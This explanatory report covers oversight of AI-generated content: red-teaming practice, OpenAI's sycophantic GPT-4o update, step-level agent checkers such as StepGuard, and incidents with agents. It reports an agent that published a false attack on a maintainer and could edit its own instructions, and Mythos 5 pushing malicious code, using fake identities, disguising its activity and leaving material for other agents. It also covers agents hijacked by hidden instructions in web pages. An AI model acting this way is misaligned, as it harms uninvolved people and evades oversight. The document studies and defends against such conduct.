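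There are good reasons not to require a record of every review. The code is meant to protect editorial independence and journalists' sources, and an official who could see who checked a sensitive article might learn who the source was. Staff can also end up filling in a log as a formality, without reviewing the content carefully.

The staffing information that publishers must document could expose implausible claims about editorial review. If two editors each work 40 hours a week and together approve 1,000 articles a week, they have at most 4.8 minutes for each, which is too little to check the facts in most news articles. This calculation would have helped test the claim by Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, that its editors reviewed and approved every article. Futurism, a technology news site, found that the network was publishing an implausible number of articles under some bylines.

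A publisher with enough staff can still fail to check an important sentence. In 2023, the technology site CNET issued corrections on 41 of 77 articles written with an AI tool, even though editors had edited the drafts before publication. A better review record would require the reviewer to make a useful check. For example, a newsroom could require a link and a time in the recording for every quotation. The reporter would then have had to find the words attributed to Poilievre in the video.

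In principle, the law rewards real review, but the code makes it hard to distinguish real review from a signature. Article 50(4) also lets publishers print AI-written text unchecked if they label it. According to the code, the label is meant to inform readers about the text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. A reader who saw such a label on the summer reading list would still have had to check whether the books existed.

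### What doesn't scale

Studio practice depends on having time to review each project. A television advertiser can wait for an answer about a script, but an image service whose users create billions of pictures a week can't hold each one for review. Netflix can also refuse to work with a partner that hides its use of AI. A public image service has little such leverage over anonymous users, who can open new accounts after a ban.

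Some studio methods can work at a larger scale if software does the routine work. A service can automatically record which model produced each output and when. It can also approve a type of use once, as Netflix does, instead of approving every picture. For example, a publisher that generates 50,000 local weather reports could have an expert approve the data source and the template, then check a sample of the reports.

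Sampling works well for finding faults in the template, because they affect every report. If the template gives the wrong day, a reviewer could notice it in the first report. But a small sample would miss most errors that affect only a few reports.

Catching simple factual errors may not require a person. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the *Sacramento Bee*, using an AI tool from its owner, McClatchy, published evening news roundups that mixed up the days of the week. Software could check every date against a calendar before publication. Judging whether a summary is fair to the people in it is harder to automate, so a publisher that generates thousands of summaries still needs enough editors to read them or has to publish fewer.

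## Red teaming before and after launch

Red teams look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it produce harmful outputs. They assess the whole system from a sample of its outputs, whereas approvers and output-layer checks review one item at a time. Fixing one weakness can prevent thousands of harmful outputs, but red teaming doesn't inspect each picture or text before it reaches its audience.

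The sample has to be fairly large because the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. If a prompt leads to harm with probability p, the chance that n attempts reveal the problem at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a prompt produces harmful output 2% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 2% chance of seeing that output. The chance rises to 64% with 50 attempts and 98% with 200. Repeating a prompt only helps if a tester thinks to try it in the first place, and no formula gives the chance of missing a kind of harm that nobody on the team has imagined.

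### One test or several

A company that tests once, just before launch, tests nearly the same product that users will get. But it has little time to make fundamental changes, and the results may no longer apply after the next update. Testing throughout development can find different faults at each stage.

Suppose a company is building a tool that writes advertisements for shops like the one selling the car seat. At the design stage, before there is anything to attack, testers can ask who might get hurt and how. They might notice that the form for product details has no field for an age limit. During training, while developers can still change how they train the model, testers might find that it produces made-up safety claims when it has little information about a product. Once engineers connect the model to shops' websites, testers might discover that the tool shortens long product descriptions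 and drops the age limit. They couldn't have found this by testing the model alone. After launch, complaints might show that shops paste in foreign-language leaflets, which nobody had thought to test.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, in several phases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, red teamers tested safeguards that were still in development. In the fourth phase, 65 red teamers held live conversations with the final model candidates through the iPhone app's voice mode.

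Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles, on its Phi-3 language models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) points out that a repair can introduce new risks. If a company tests a product once before launch, fixes the problems it finds and then releases the product, it hasn't tested the version it releases.

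### The model and the product around it

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. The products included standalone models and applications that connect a model to other software, such as an assistant that summarises a user's emails.

Red-teaming results for a model don't apply directly to a product that uses it. The product may have filters that block output the model would otherwise produce, or it may give the model access to private data. The risk also depends on the intended use. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patients' records in another, where its mistakes could do much more damage.

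In one video-processing application, the team found a serious security weakness in an outdated piece of ordinary software. No test of the AI model would have revealed it. The developers updated the software and isolated it from the network.

Testing a model without its safeguards is still useful for planning. Before outside red teamers tested 4o image generation, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI's staff examined what the model could do and used the results to decide where the outside testers should concentrate. Testing safeguards separately, as OpenAI did with Sora 2's checks, can also show which ones block harmful content.

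### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as, and sometimes better than, sophisticated ones that need access to a model's inner workings. Real attackers also tend to use the simple ones. A company that prepares only for the attacks in research papers could therefore miss the most likely ones.

Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when such a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. In one operation, testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. Because one picture of a male boss isn't evidence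 of bias, they generated 50 pictures from each prompt and labelled the people by hand. To find the car seat problem, a tester would have to play a busy marketing manager who forgets the age limit.

Red teams can look for harms that nobody has defined yet. When models became more persuasive, for example, Microsoft's red team investigated whether one could run scams automatically. Benchmarks give every model the same set of test questions, which makes models easy to compare, but they cover only harms that have already been defined.

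Automation lets a team run more tests. Microsoft's free toolkit PyRIT generates variations of test prompts, runs them and scores the answers. A language model can score answers well on simple questions, such as whether they contain hate speech, but it is less reliable in fields such as medicine, where Microsoft's team has relied on experts. People also have to consider how users in different cultures would understand an answer. The team tested Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training given only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training data.

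### Turning a finding into a lasting test

A red team's findings are most useful if the company can test for them again after every change. For 4o image generation, OpenAI built automated tests from thousands of conversations in which outside red teamers had tried to get around the safeguards. It then reran the safeguards on these conversations to measure the downside of adding chat refusals.

The company also had software write thousands of new test conversations from its content policies, with and without uploaded images. Similar results on both sets gave OpenAI more confidence that the safeguards worked consistently. But conversations written from a policy are unlikely to reveal harms that the policy's writers overlooked.

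Developers can also turn red teamers' findings into training material. For GPT-4o's voice features, OpenAI used some of the findings to generate more examples, and reused the red teamers' data to test whether safeguards worked across different voices.

An automated test of known weaknesses can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a system has 400 weaknesses, and a red team finds 100 of them. If the developers fix only those 100, the score on a test that covers them rises from 0% to 100%, but 300 weaknesses remain. The red team can get a more realistic result by showing the developers only 70 of the findings and keeping the other 30 for testing. If the repairs also fix most of the 30, they probably address the underlying causes, but if they fix none, the developers have patched individual cases.

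OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its automated tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, whose results apply only to a fixed set of hostile prompts and to the model and safeguards tested. After studying how harm occurs in real use, the company also moved from checking outputs against a list of forbidden categories towards assessing whether they would be harmful. This should make the tests more relevant, but users have to encounter a new harm before the company can learn from it.

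### How a sycophantic update reached ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The problem began in training, where OpenAI uses reward signals to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

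Before launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide on launches specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but the company hadn't yet made this work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, although the company also tested answers about subjects such as suicide.

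OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one. The users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI went with the good A/B results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

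The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in both the training and the trial. The expert testers judged for themselves how the model should behave, so their unease was more independent evidence than another set of favourable ratings would have been.

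The trial also couldn't show every important effect of longer use. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone who angrily wants to quit a job may give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages quitting, then regret the decision a month later.

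OpenAI could have prevented the launch by taking the testers more seriously, but better measurements would have made the choice clearer. For example, testers could show a model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. If OpenAI had run such a test after each training change, and again after combining the changes, it might have found the problem before it had to decide whether to release the update. But companies can't test for every possible fault, so they also need a rule for what to do when experienced testers are uneasy and the numbers look good.

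The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had clearly shown a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

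OpenAI then promised to block launches over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' judgment. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback, and said it would publish the known limitations of smaller updates too.

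Giving testers' impressions more weight will probably cause some false alarms, because people can also dislike a harmless change in style. A company could limit the disruption by treating unease as a reason to investigate. In this case, spending a few days finding out why the model felt wrong would have disrupted OpenAI far less than withdrawing it.

### Tests that the law forbids

Developers can't fully test whether their safeguards prevent some of the worst outputs, because producing those outputs is a crime. Hanson (2025), a British Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are either legally barred from testing whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or face serious legal risk if they do.

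Most companies have therefore used indirect and imperfect methods, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For instance, a developer can use ordinary photographs to test whether a classifier recognises children, and separately test whether the system blocks sexual images of adults. Good results on both tests don't prove that the safeguards would block illegal images of children. A developer may be able to work with consenting volunteers to test safeguards for intimate images of adults, but no such option exists for children.

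Britain has passed a law that could allow direct testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's page on the Act. Two of its sections let ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers, covering all three kinds of material in Hanson's letter. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

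These sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they don't make testing legal by themselves. Ministers must first make regulations that create the defence, and then authorise each tester, including any developer that wants to rely on it.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images, as possible testers. The government also promises a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. AISI is working with the Home Office on the conditions for testing.

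The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that authorised testers would be able to assess models before release. Developers could then find failures that they could otherwise discover only after someone had used the product to commit a crime. However, the change would permit testing without requiring it, so a company that neglects safety may not apply. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but said that testing should be mandatory.

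### When red teaming only reassures

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent red-teaming exercises and the research literature. They found significant uncertainty about what the term means and what role red teaming can play in regulation. They accept that it can be valuable and that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

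A company can truthfully announce that experts spent weeks attacking its product without revealing whether they found any problems or whether anyone fixed them. The experts may have tested an earlier version, or only the model rather than the whole product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that the practice focuses too narrowly on flaws in models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft agree that testing only models isn't enough, so their team attacks whole products. They also believe no system can be completely secure. In their view, the aim is to make a successful attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker, and repeated rounds of testing and repair can increase that effort even though some weaknesses remain.

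This is a good argument for red teaming, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft's products became safer. The evidence is mainly case studies by the team that did the work, and it doesn't compare products that had red teaming with similar ones that didn't. Anthropic's published results for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers are more informative on this point because they include the number of attempts and the serious vulnerabilities found in each version.

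The argument about cost also applies only to people who are trying to cause harm. Making attacks more expensive won't stop the advertisement from the shop with the car seat, because the shop isn't attacking anything. It also wouldn't have helped the ChatGPT users who received bad advice from a sycophantic model without asking for it. To prevent such harm, a company has to test what happens when people use its product as intended, and be willing to delay the launch if the results are bad.

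## AI agents that produce and publish content on their own

A person can look at a finished newspaper article, television advertisement or portrait in a game and decide whether to release it, but an AI agent's work may never reach a point where this is possible. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a publishing account. The model proposes an action, and software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. This loop can run for hours or days without anyone watching.

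An AI agent can publish content as one of many actions in a task. It might research a subject, email someone with a question, publish an article and reply to the comments before its operator looks at any of it. By then, the operator can only do post-publication review. Late-stage review requires the operator to decide in advance which actions release content to an audience, and to have the software pause for review before each one.

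### An agent that runs a newsletter

In an invented example, a charity uses an agent to produce a weekly newsletter about children's product safety for 20,000 subscribers. The table shows which of the agent's steps the charity could undo and where it might place checks.

| Step | Can the charity undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read recall notices and news sites | Yes | Save a copy of every source |
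| Email a manufacturer with a question | No | Second model reads the email; ten a day at most |
| Write the issue | Yes | Compare each claim with the saved source |
| Remove people who unsubscribe | Yes, with a backup | Back up the list daily |
| Put the issue on the website | Partly, because readers may copy it | Output-layer check, then a two-hour delay |
| Send the issue to all subscribers | No | An editor approves it |
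| Answer a reader | No | An editor approves any answer about safety |
| Change its own standing instructions | Yes, if the old version survives | An editor approves the change |

Suppose a manufacturer recalls car seats made in May, but the agent writes "March" in its newsletter. Correcting the month takes seconds while the issue is a draft. If the issue goes out and 45% of the 20,000 subscribers open it, 9,000 people read the wrong month. If 45% of those readers open the correction, 4,950 never see it. Regular readers probably open both emails, so the real number would be lower, but some parents would still keep using a faulty seat.

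Checking only before irreversible steps also limits false stops. Suppose one issue takes 60 steps, and a check wrongly stops 1% of the harmless steps it examines, with independent errors. About 45% of issues will have at least one false stop if the check examines every step, compared with about 5% if it examines only the five steps that send something outside the charity.

A step that seems harmless can make a later one dangerous. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, Olejnik describes an agent that apparently had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal platform and posted material from it on ClawdINT, an open site where agents publish analyses of current events. The post was well written and identified its source correctly, so it would have passed a quality check. A check before publication also has to cover whether the agent had permission to share what it had read.

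### Judging the whole run or the next action

A checker can examine an agent's trajectory, which is the full record of its actions and their results, or examine each action before the software carries it out. A trajectory of n steps consists of

request, available tools, (action 1, result 1), …, (action n, result n).

A step-level check evaluates an agent's next proposed action before its result is known, using the request, the tools and the steps so far. It has less evidence than a check on the finished trajectory, but it can prevent the action.

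The agent's final message may reveal very little about what it did. The newsletter agent could finish with "Issue sent, 14 readers answered" after emailing the subscriber list to a stranger. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a checker that looks for unsafe behaviour anywhere in the trajectory and classifies where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm resulted. For the leaked list, these might be an instruction hidden in a web page, an action taken without confirmation and a loss of privacy. The charity could use that diagnosis to change the process, for example by removing the agent's access to the full list.

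*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own step-level checker with AgentDoG, two general content filters and a large general-purpose model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. One set of single steps tests whether a checker detects that instructions hidden in emails or web pages have hijacked the agent, and the other tests whether it detects an agent carrying out a user's harmful request.

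| Checker | Whole trajectories | Steps: hijacked agents | Steps: harmful requests | Steps: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Guard (content filter) | 19.1 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 38.6 |
| LlamaGuard3 (content filter) | 15.7 | 26.1 | 82.3 | 54.2 |
| AgentDoG | 77.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 | 61.1 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 93.0 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 84.4 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 83.3 |

The content filters did badly on whole trajectories and on hijacked agents, probably because they learned to recognise harmful text, such as threats or dangerous instructions, and an email that forwards a list of addresses contains none. But both filters did slightly better than StepGuard when the request itself was harmful, so a company that runs agents for the public has a reason to use both kinds of check.

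AgentDoG's average accuracy on single steps was 52.5%. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that it caught at least 90% of the unsafe steps, but also flagged about two-thirds of the safe steps in the hijacking test and about 95% in the other test. A likely reason is that AgentDoG was trained to judge complete trajectories. If a web page contains a hidden instruction and the agent ignores it, the instruction is still in the record, and a checker can easily mistake it for a sign that the next action is dangerous.

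Zheng and colleagues designed StepGuard's training examples to teach this distinction. They used software to generate simulated tasks in which an agent does something unsafe at a known step, then to return to the moment before that step and generate two safe alternatives. In one, the agent refuses to continue, and in the other, it recognises the danger and finishes the task another way. A fourth example uses the same tools for an ordinary task. In the newsletter example, the unsafe version would email the subscriber list to an address hidden in a web page, while one of the safe versions would ignore the address and keep summarising the page. StepGuard therefore can't succeed by treating every use of email, or every suspicious page, as unsafe.

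After this first stage of training, StepGuard still flagged too many safe actions. The researchers added a second stage that gave more weight to whichever group of actions, safe or unsafe, StepGuard classified less accurately. The gap in accuracy between the two groups was 8 points with this weighting, compared with 13 points for the same training without it. The task completion rate of agents under StepGuard's supervision then rose by up to 6.7 points, while the rate of successful attacks rose by 0.3 points.

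In live tests on two benchmarks, StepGuard could block an agent's actions before they took effect. It reduced successful attacks by an average of 77.3% and lowered task performance by 2.8 points. If 20 of every 100 attacks succeeded without the guard, four or five would succeed with it. StepGuard has only 4 billion parameters, so running it at each step costs much less than running a model like GPT-5.4.

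These benchmarks test whether an attacker can make an agent do something its user didn't want, so they don't show whether StepGuard would detect the wrong month in a recall notice. The charity asked for the newsletter to be sent, so it also needs a check that compares the text with its sources.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

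*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts what Shambaugh learned when the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator had set up the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act through its own accounts or a person's. The operator didn't review the hit piece before it was published and let the agent run for six more days.

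The agent's standing instructions told it to have strong opinions and not back down, and also not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Shambaugh considers these instructions unremarkable and sees no sign of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could also edit the instructions, so the operator couldn't say when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Written instructions influence an agent's behaviour but don't stop the software from carrying out an action that breaks them.

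The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without the operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. He found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This supports his view, but it shows only that software was running continuously, and the operator could have sent it a message at any time.

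The agent apologised within the same 59 hours, but its post, which gave a false account of Shambaugh's conduct, stayed online. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The Ars Technica article with AI-fabricated quotations covered this case and attributed the quotations to him.

Review worked for the code because a maintainer had to accept it before it could become part of matplotlib. The agent could publish to its blog without any comparable review. The operator had asked for a blog partly as a convenient way to see what the agent was doing, so the only regular check took place after publication. A private log would have given the operator the same information. A step-level check could also have held any post that criticised a named person.

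404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that wrote angry blog posts after volunteers rejected its work. Two cases don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that an operator should test how an agent responds to rejection before letting it publish.

### Unwanted acts of kindness

The AI Village emails caused much milder harm, and the agents sent them in response to a well-meant request. AI Village is a project by the non-profit Sage in which several agents with computers and a shared group chat work towards goals while anyone can watch. According to Willison, who reconstructed what happened, the goal for Christmas Day 2025 was "Do random acts of kindness".

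The agents responded by sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, according to a project summary quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, was furious about a thank-you message, and other recipients complained. The agents then switched to approaches that asked for consent, including a prototype opt-in service.

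An output-layer check on any one email might have found nothing wrong, since each was a polite thank-you note. The recipients objected to unrequested praise from a machine, and the number of emails made it worse. A check on the plan would have revealed more, since someone who read "email hundreds of programmers we don't know" before the first message went out could have asked whether the programmers would welcome it.

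According to Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. That is a reasonable argument for running the experiment but a weaker one for letting the agents email strangers, because Sage could have seen the same choices if the messages had gone to volunteers or a test inbox.

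### What the model answered when researchers asked

The most serious of these cases happened during a safety test in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

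In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

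During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have changed what it did. The researchers took the summary of its work that agent software writes when the full record becomes too long, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

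It took about four additions on average before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true attack rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

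Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in three models.

These results support a separate check before a serious action, because a model may judge an action better when asked about it directly than when trying to finish a difficult task. The software has to enforce the answer, because giving it to the agent as advice might have little effect. Mythos 5 continued to attack even though it had information that usually led it to answer correctly when asked.

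Asking the question might not have been enough in July, because without the added information, Mythos 5 usually failed to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope. All the models also gave some invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file.

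A checker that accepts the agent's account of the situation could therefore make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify the behaviour. A better check would also use facts from outside the agent's record, such as a list of the systems that belong to the exercise. Software could enforce some limits without judging the agent's reasons, for instance by preventing the agent from creating accounts on any site not on the list.

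The newsletter's checker needs the same independence. If the agent reports that a manufacturer has confirmed the recall date, the checker should look for the manufacturer's email in the saved records rather than rely on the agent's summary of it.

### When agents reuse each other's work

Stopping an agent doesn't remove material it has already left for others to use. During the July test, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used this material, according to UK AISI.

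One test can't show how common this is, but it points to a weakness in any late-stage review that only rejects bad items. Suppose several agents write articles for the charity's newsletter in a shared folder, and one invents a quotation. An editor who rejects that article keeps it from subscribers, but the other agents may already have read the draft and used the quotation in their own articles. The editor would have to catch it in each of those articles, and could miss one.

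A check before the draft enters the shared folder would stop the other agents from seeing it. If an editor finds the problem later, the charity could move the draft to where people can inspect it but agents can't, and restart any agents that have read it. Both measures could waste time, because agents that can't see each other's failed work may repeat honest mistakes.

### Approving requests by habit

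An operator who can stop an agent may still rarely intervene. When the agent MJ Rathbun reported a comment or mention, its operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", according to the statement that Shambaugh published. The operator described typical replies as five to ten words long and supervision as minimal. Even after the agent reported the negative reaction to its attack, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

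This is one anonymous person's account, so it can't show how most operators behave, but it does show how easily a routine of quick replies can replace supervision. Telling the agent to decide for itself spares the operator the effort of answering each question. The operator had no obvious reason to expect that one of the comments would lead to an attack on a stranger.

Frequent requests also make it easier to miss rare problems. If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its operator will see a harmful one about every 17 days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Automation bias can make the problem worse if the agent presents each request with a confident explanation.

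The maintainers who received code from agents in February and July were in a better position to judge it because they knew their projects and accepting bad code would have caused problems for them. In July, the maintainer's refusal was one of the main things that limited the damage, but UK AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It is also unfair to make strangers the main safeguard against someone else's agent, since they haven't agreed to do the work.

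For the newsletter, the charity could replace hundreds of small requests with one approval a week. The editor would see the finished issue, each safety claim beside its source, and the number of recipients. The agent wouldn't need approval to run another web search. The charity could also occasionally send the editor a test issue with a known error to check whether they are still reading.

### Drafts, delays and limits

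The simplest safeguard is to let the agent write drafts but give it no means of sending them, so that a person can reject them first. The attack on Shambaugh would have stayed offline if the operator had read it and objected, although someone in the habit of replying "you respond" might have approved it unread. Reviewing drafts also takes a lot of time. Reading 300 thank-you emails at a minute each would take five hours, which would defeat the purpose of having agents write them.

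A delay requires less attention because the item goes out unless someone stops it. The charity's two-hour hold gives an editor time to spot a mistake on the website and a manufacturer time to answer the agent's question, but it also delays urgent warnings. A delay doesn't help if nobody looks at the item before it goes out. MJ Rathbun apologized after people had reacted to its post, and nobody could have reacted to a post in a private queue.

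Limits on volume work even when nobody is paying attention. The most messages that an agent can send before someone intervenes is

messages allowed per day × days until someone notices.

If someone notices a problem after two days, an agent limited to 300 emails a day could have sent 600, while one limited to ten a day could have sent 20. An operator can also limit the audience, for instance by letting the agent write only to people who have contacted it first. But limits slow down useful work, and they do little about a single damaging item, such as the one post in which MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh. A limit on each agent also fails if one person can run a hundred agents, a risk that Shambaugh raises.

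A separate reviewing model can check every outgoing message without tiring. The operator has to pay for the extra computation and deal with messages that are wrongly blocked, and the reviewer may repeat the writing model's mistakes because different models' errors are correlated. The charity could reduce the risk of repeated mistakes by giving the reviewer the original recall notice and asking specific questions such as "Does the month in the draft match the notice?", which is easier to answer reliably than "Is this newsletter safe?"

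Human approval costs the most per item, so it makes sense to reserve it for irreversible steps that could do serious damage. The charity can't unsend an email telling a reader how to unsubscribe, but a mistake in it would do little harm, so it doesn't need approval. An editor should approve an issue that goes to 20,000 parents, or an answer about whether a particular seat is safe. If the editor is ill, the software should leave the issue unsent. Missing a week might leave parents without a warning, so the charity should have a second person who can approve urgent recall notices.

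The operator also needs a way to stop the agent when one of these measures fails. In July, UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert because it controlled the machines. Shambaugh could not identify MJ Rathbun's operator. A working contact address in everything an agent publishes would let affected people ask for help, though an operator who wants to stay hidden won't provide one.

### Where agents can publish freely

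Checking everything would waste effort on content that can do little harm. Suppose an agent posts hourly river levels for 200 subscribed anglers, and one post in 500 contains a mistake that costs its readers 50 cents in total. The expected harm is a tenth of a cent per post. Paying a person $20 an hour to spend a minute checking each post would cost about 33 cents per post, more than 300 times the harm it could prevent. An automatic comparison with the sensor reading would be a better use of money.

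Letting agents publish without prior approval can also be useful when readers know they are reading unreviewed AI content. AI Village's agents could write to people who had joined the prototype service, and researchers would still see how the agents behaved. Immediate publication lets readers report mistakes while they are easy to correct, and operators who don't have to approve trivial posts have more time for important ones.

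The risk depends on both the content and where it appears. A river-level post becomes dangerous if people use it to decide whether to evacuate, even though the agent and its website haven't changed. MJ Rathbun's blog also looked low-risk when it described bug fixes, but its operator had effectively approved everything the agent might post there. A narrower permission could have covered posts about the agent's own code and required approval for any post about a person. The software would then need to recognise when a post falls outside the permission, which is easier for a step-level check than judging whether the post is fair.
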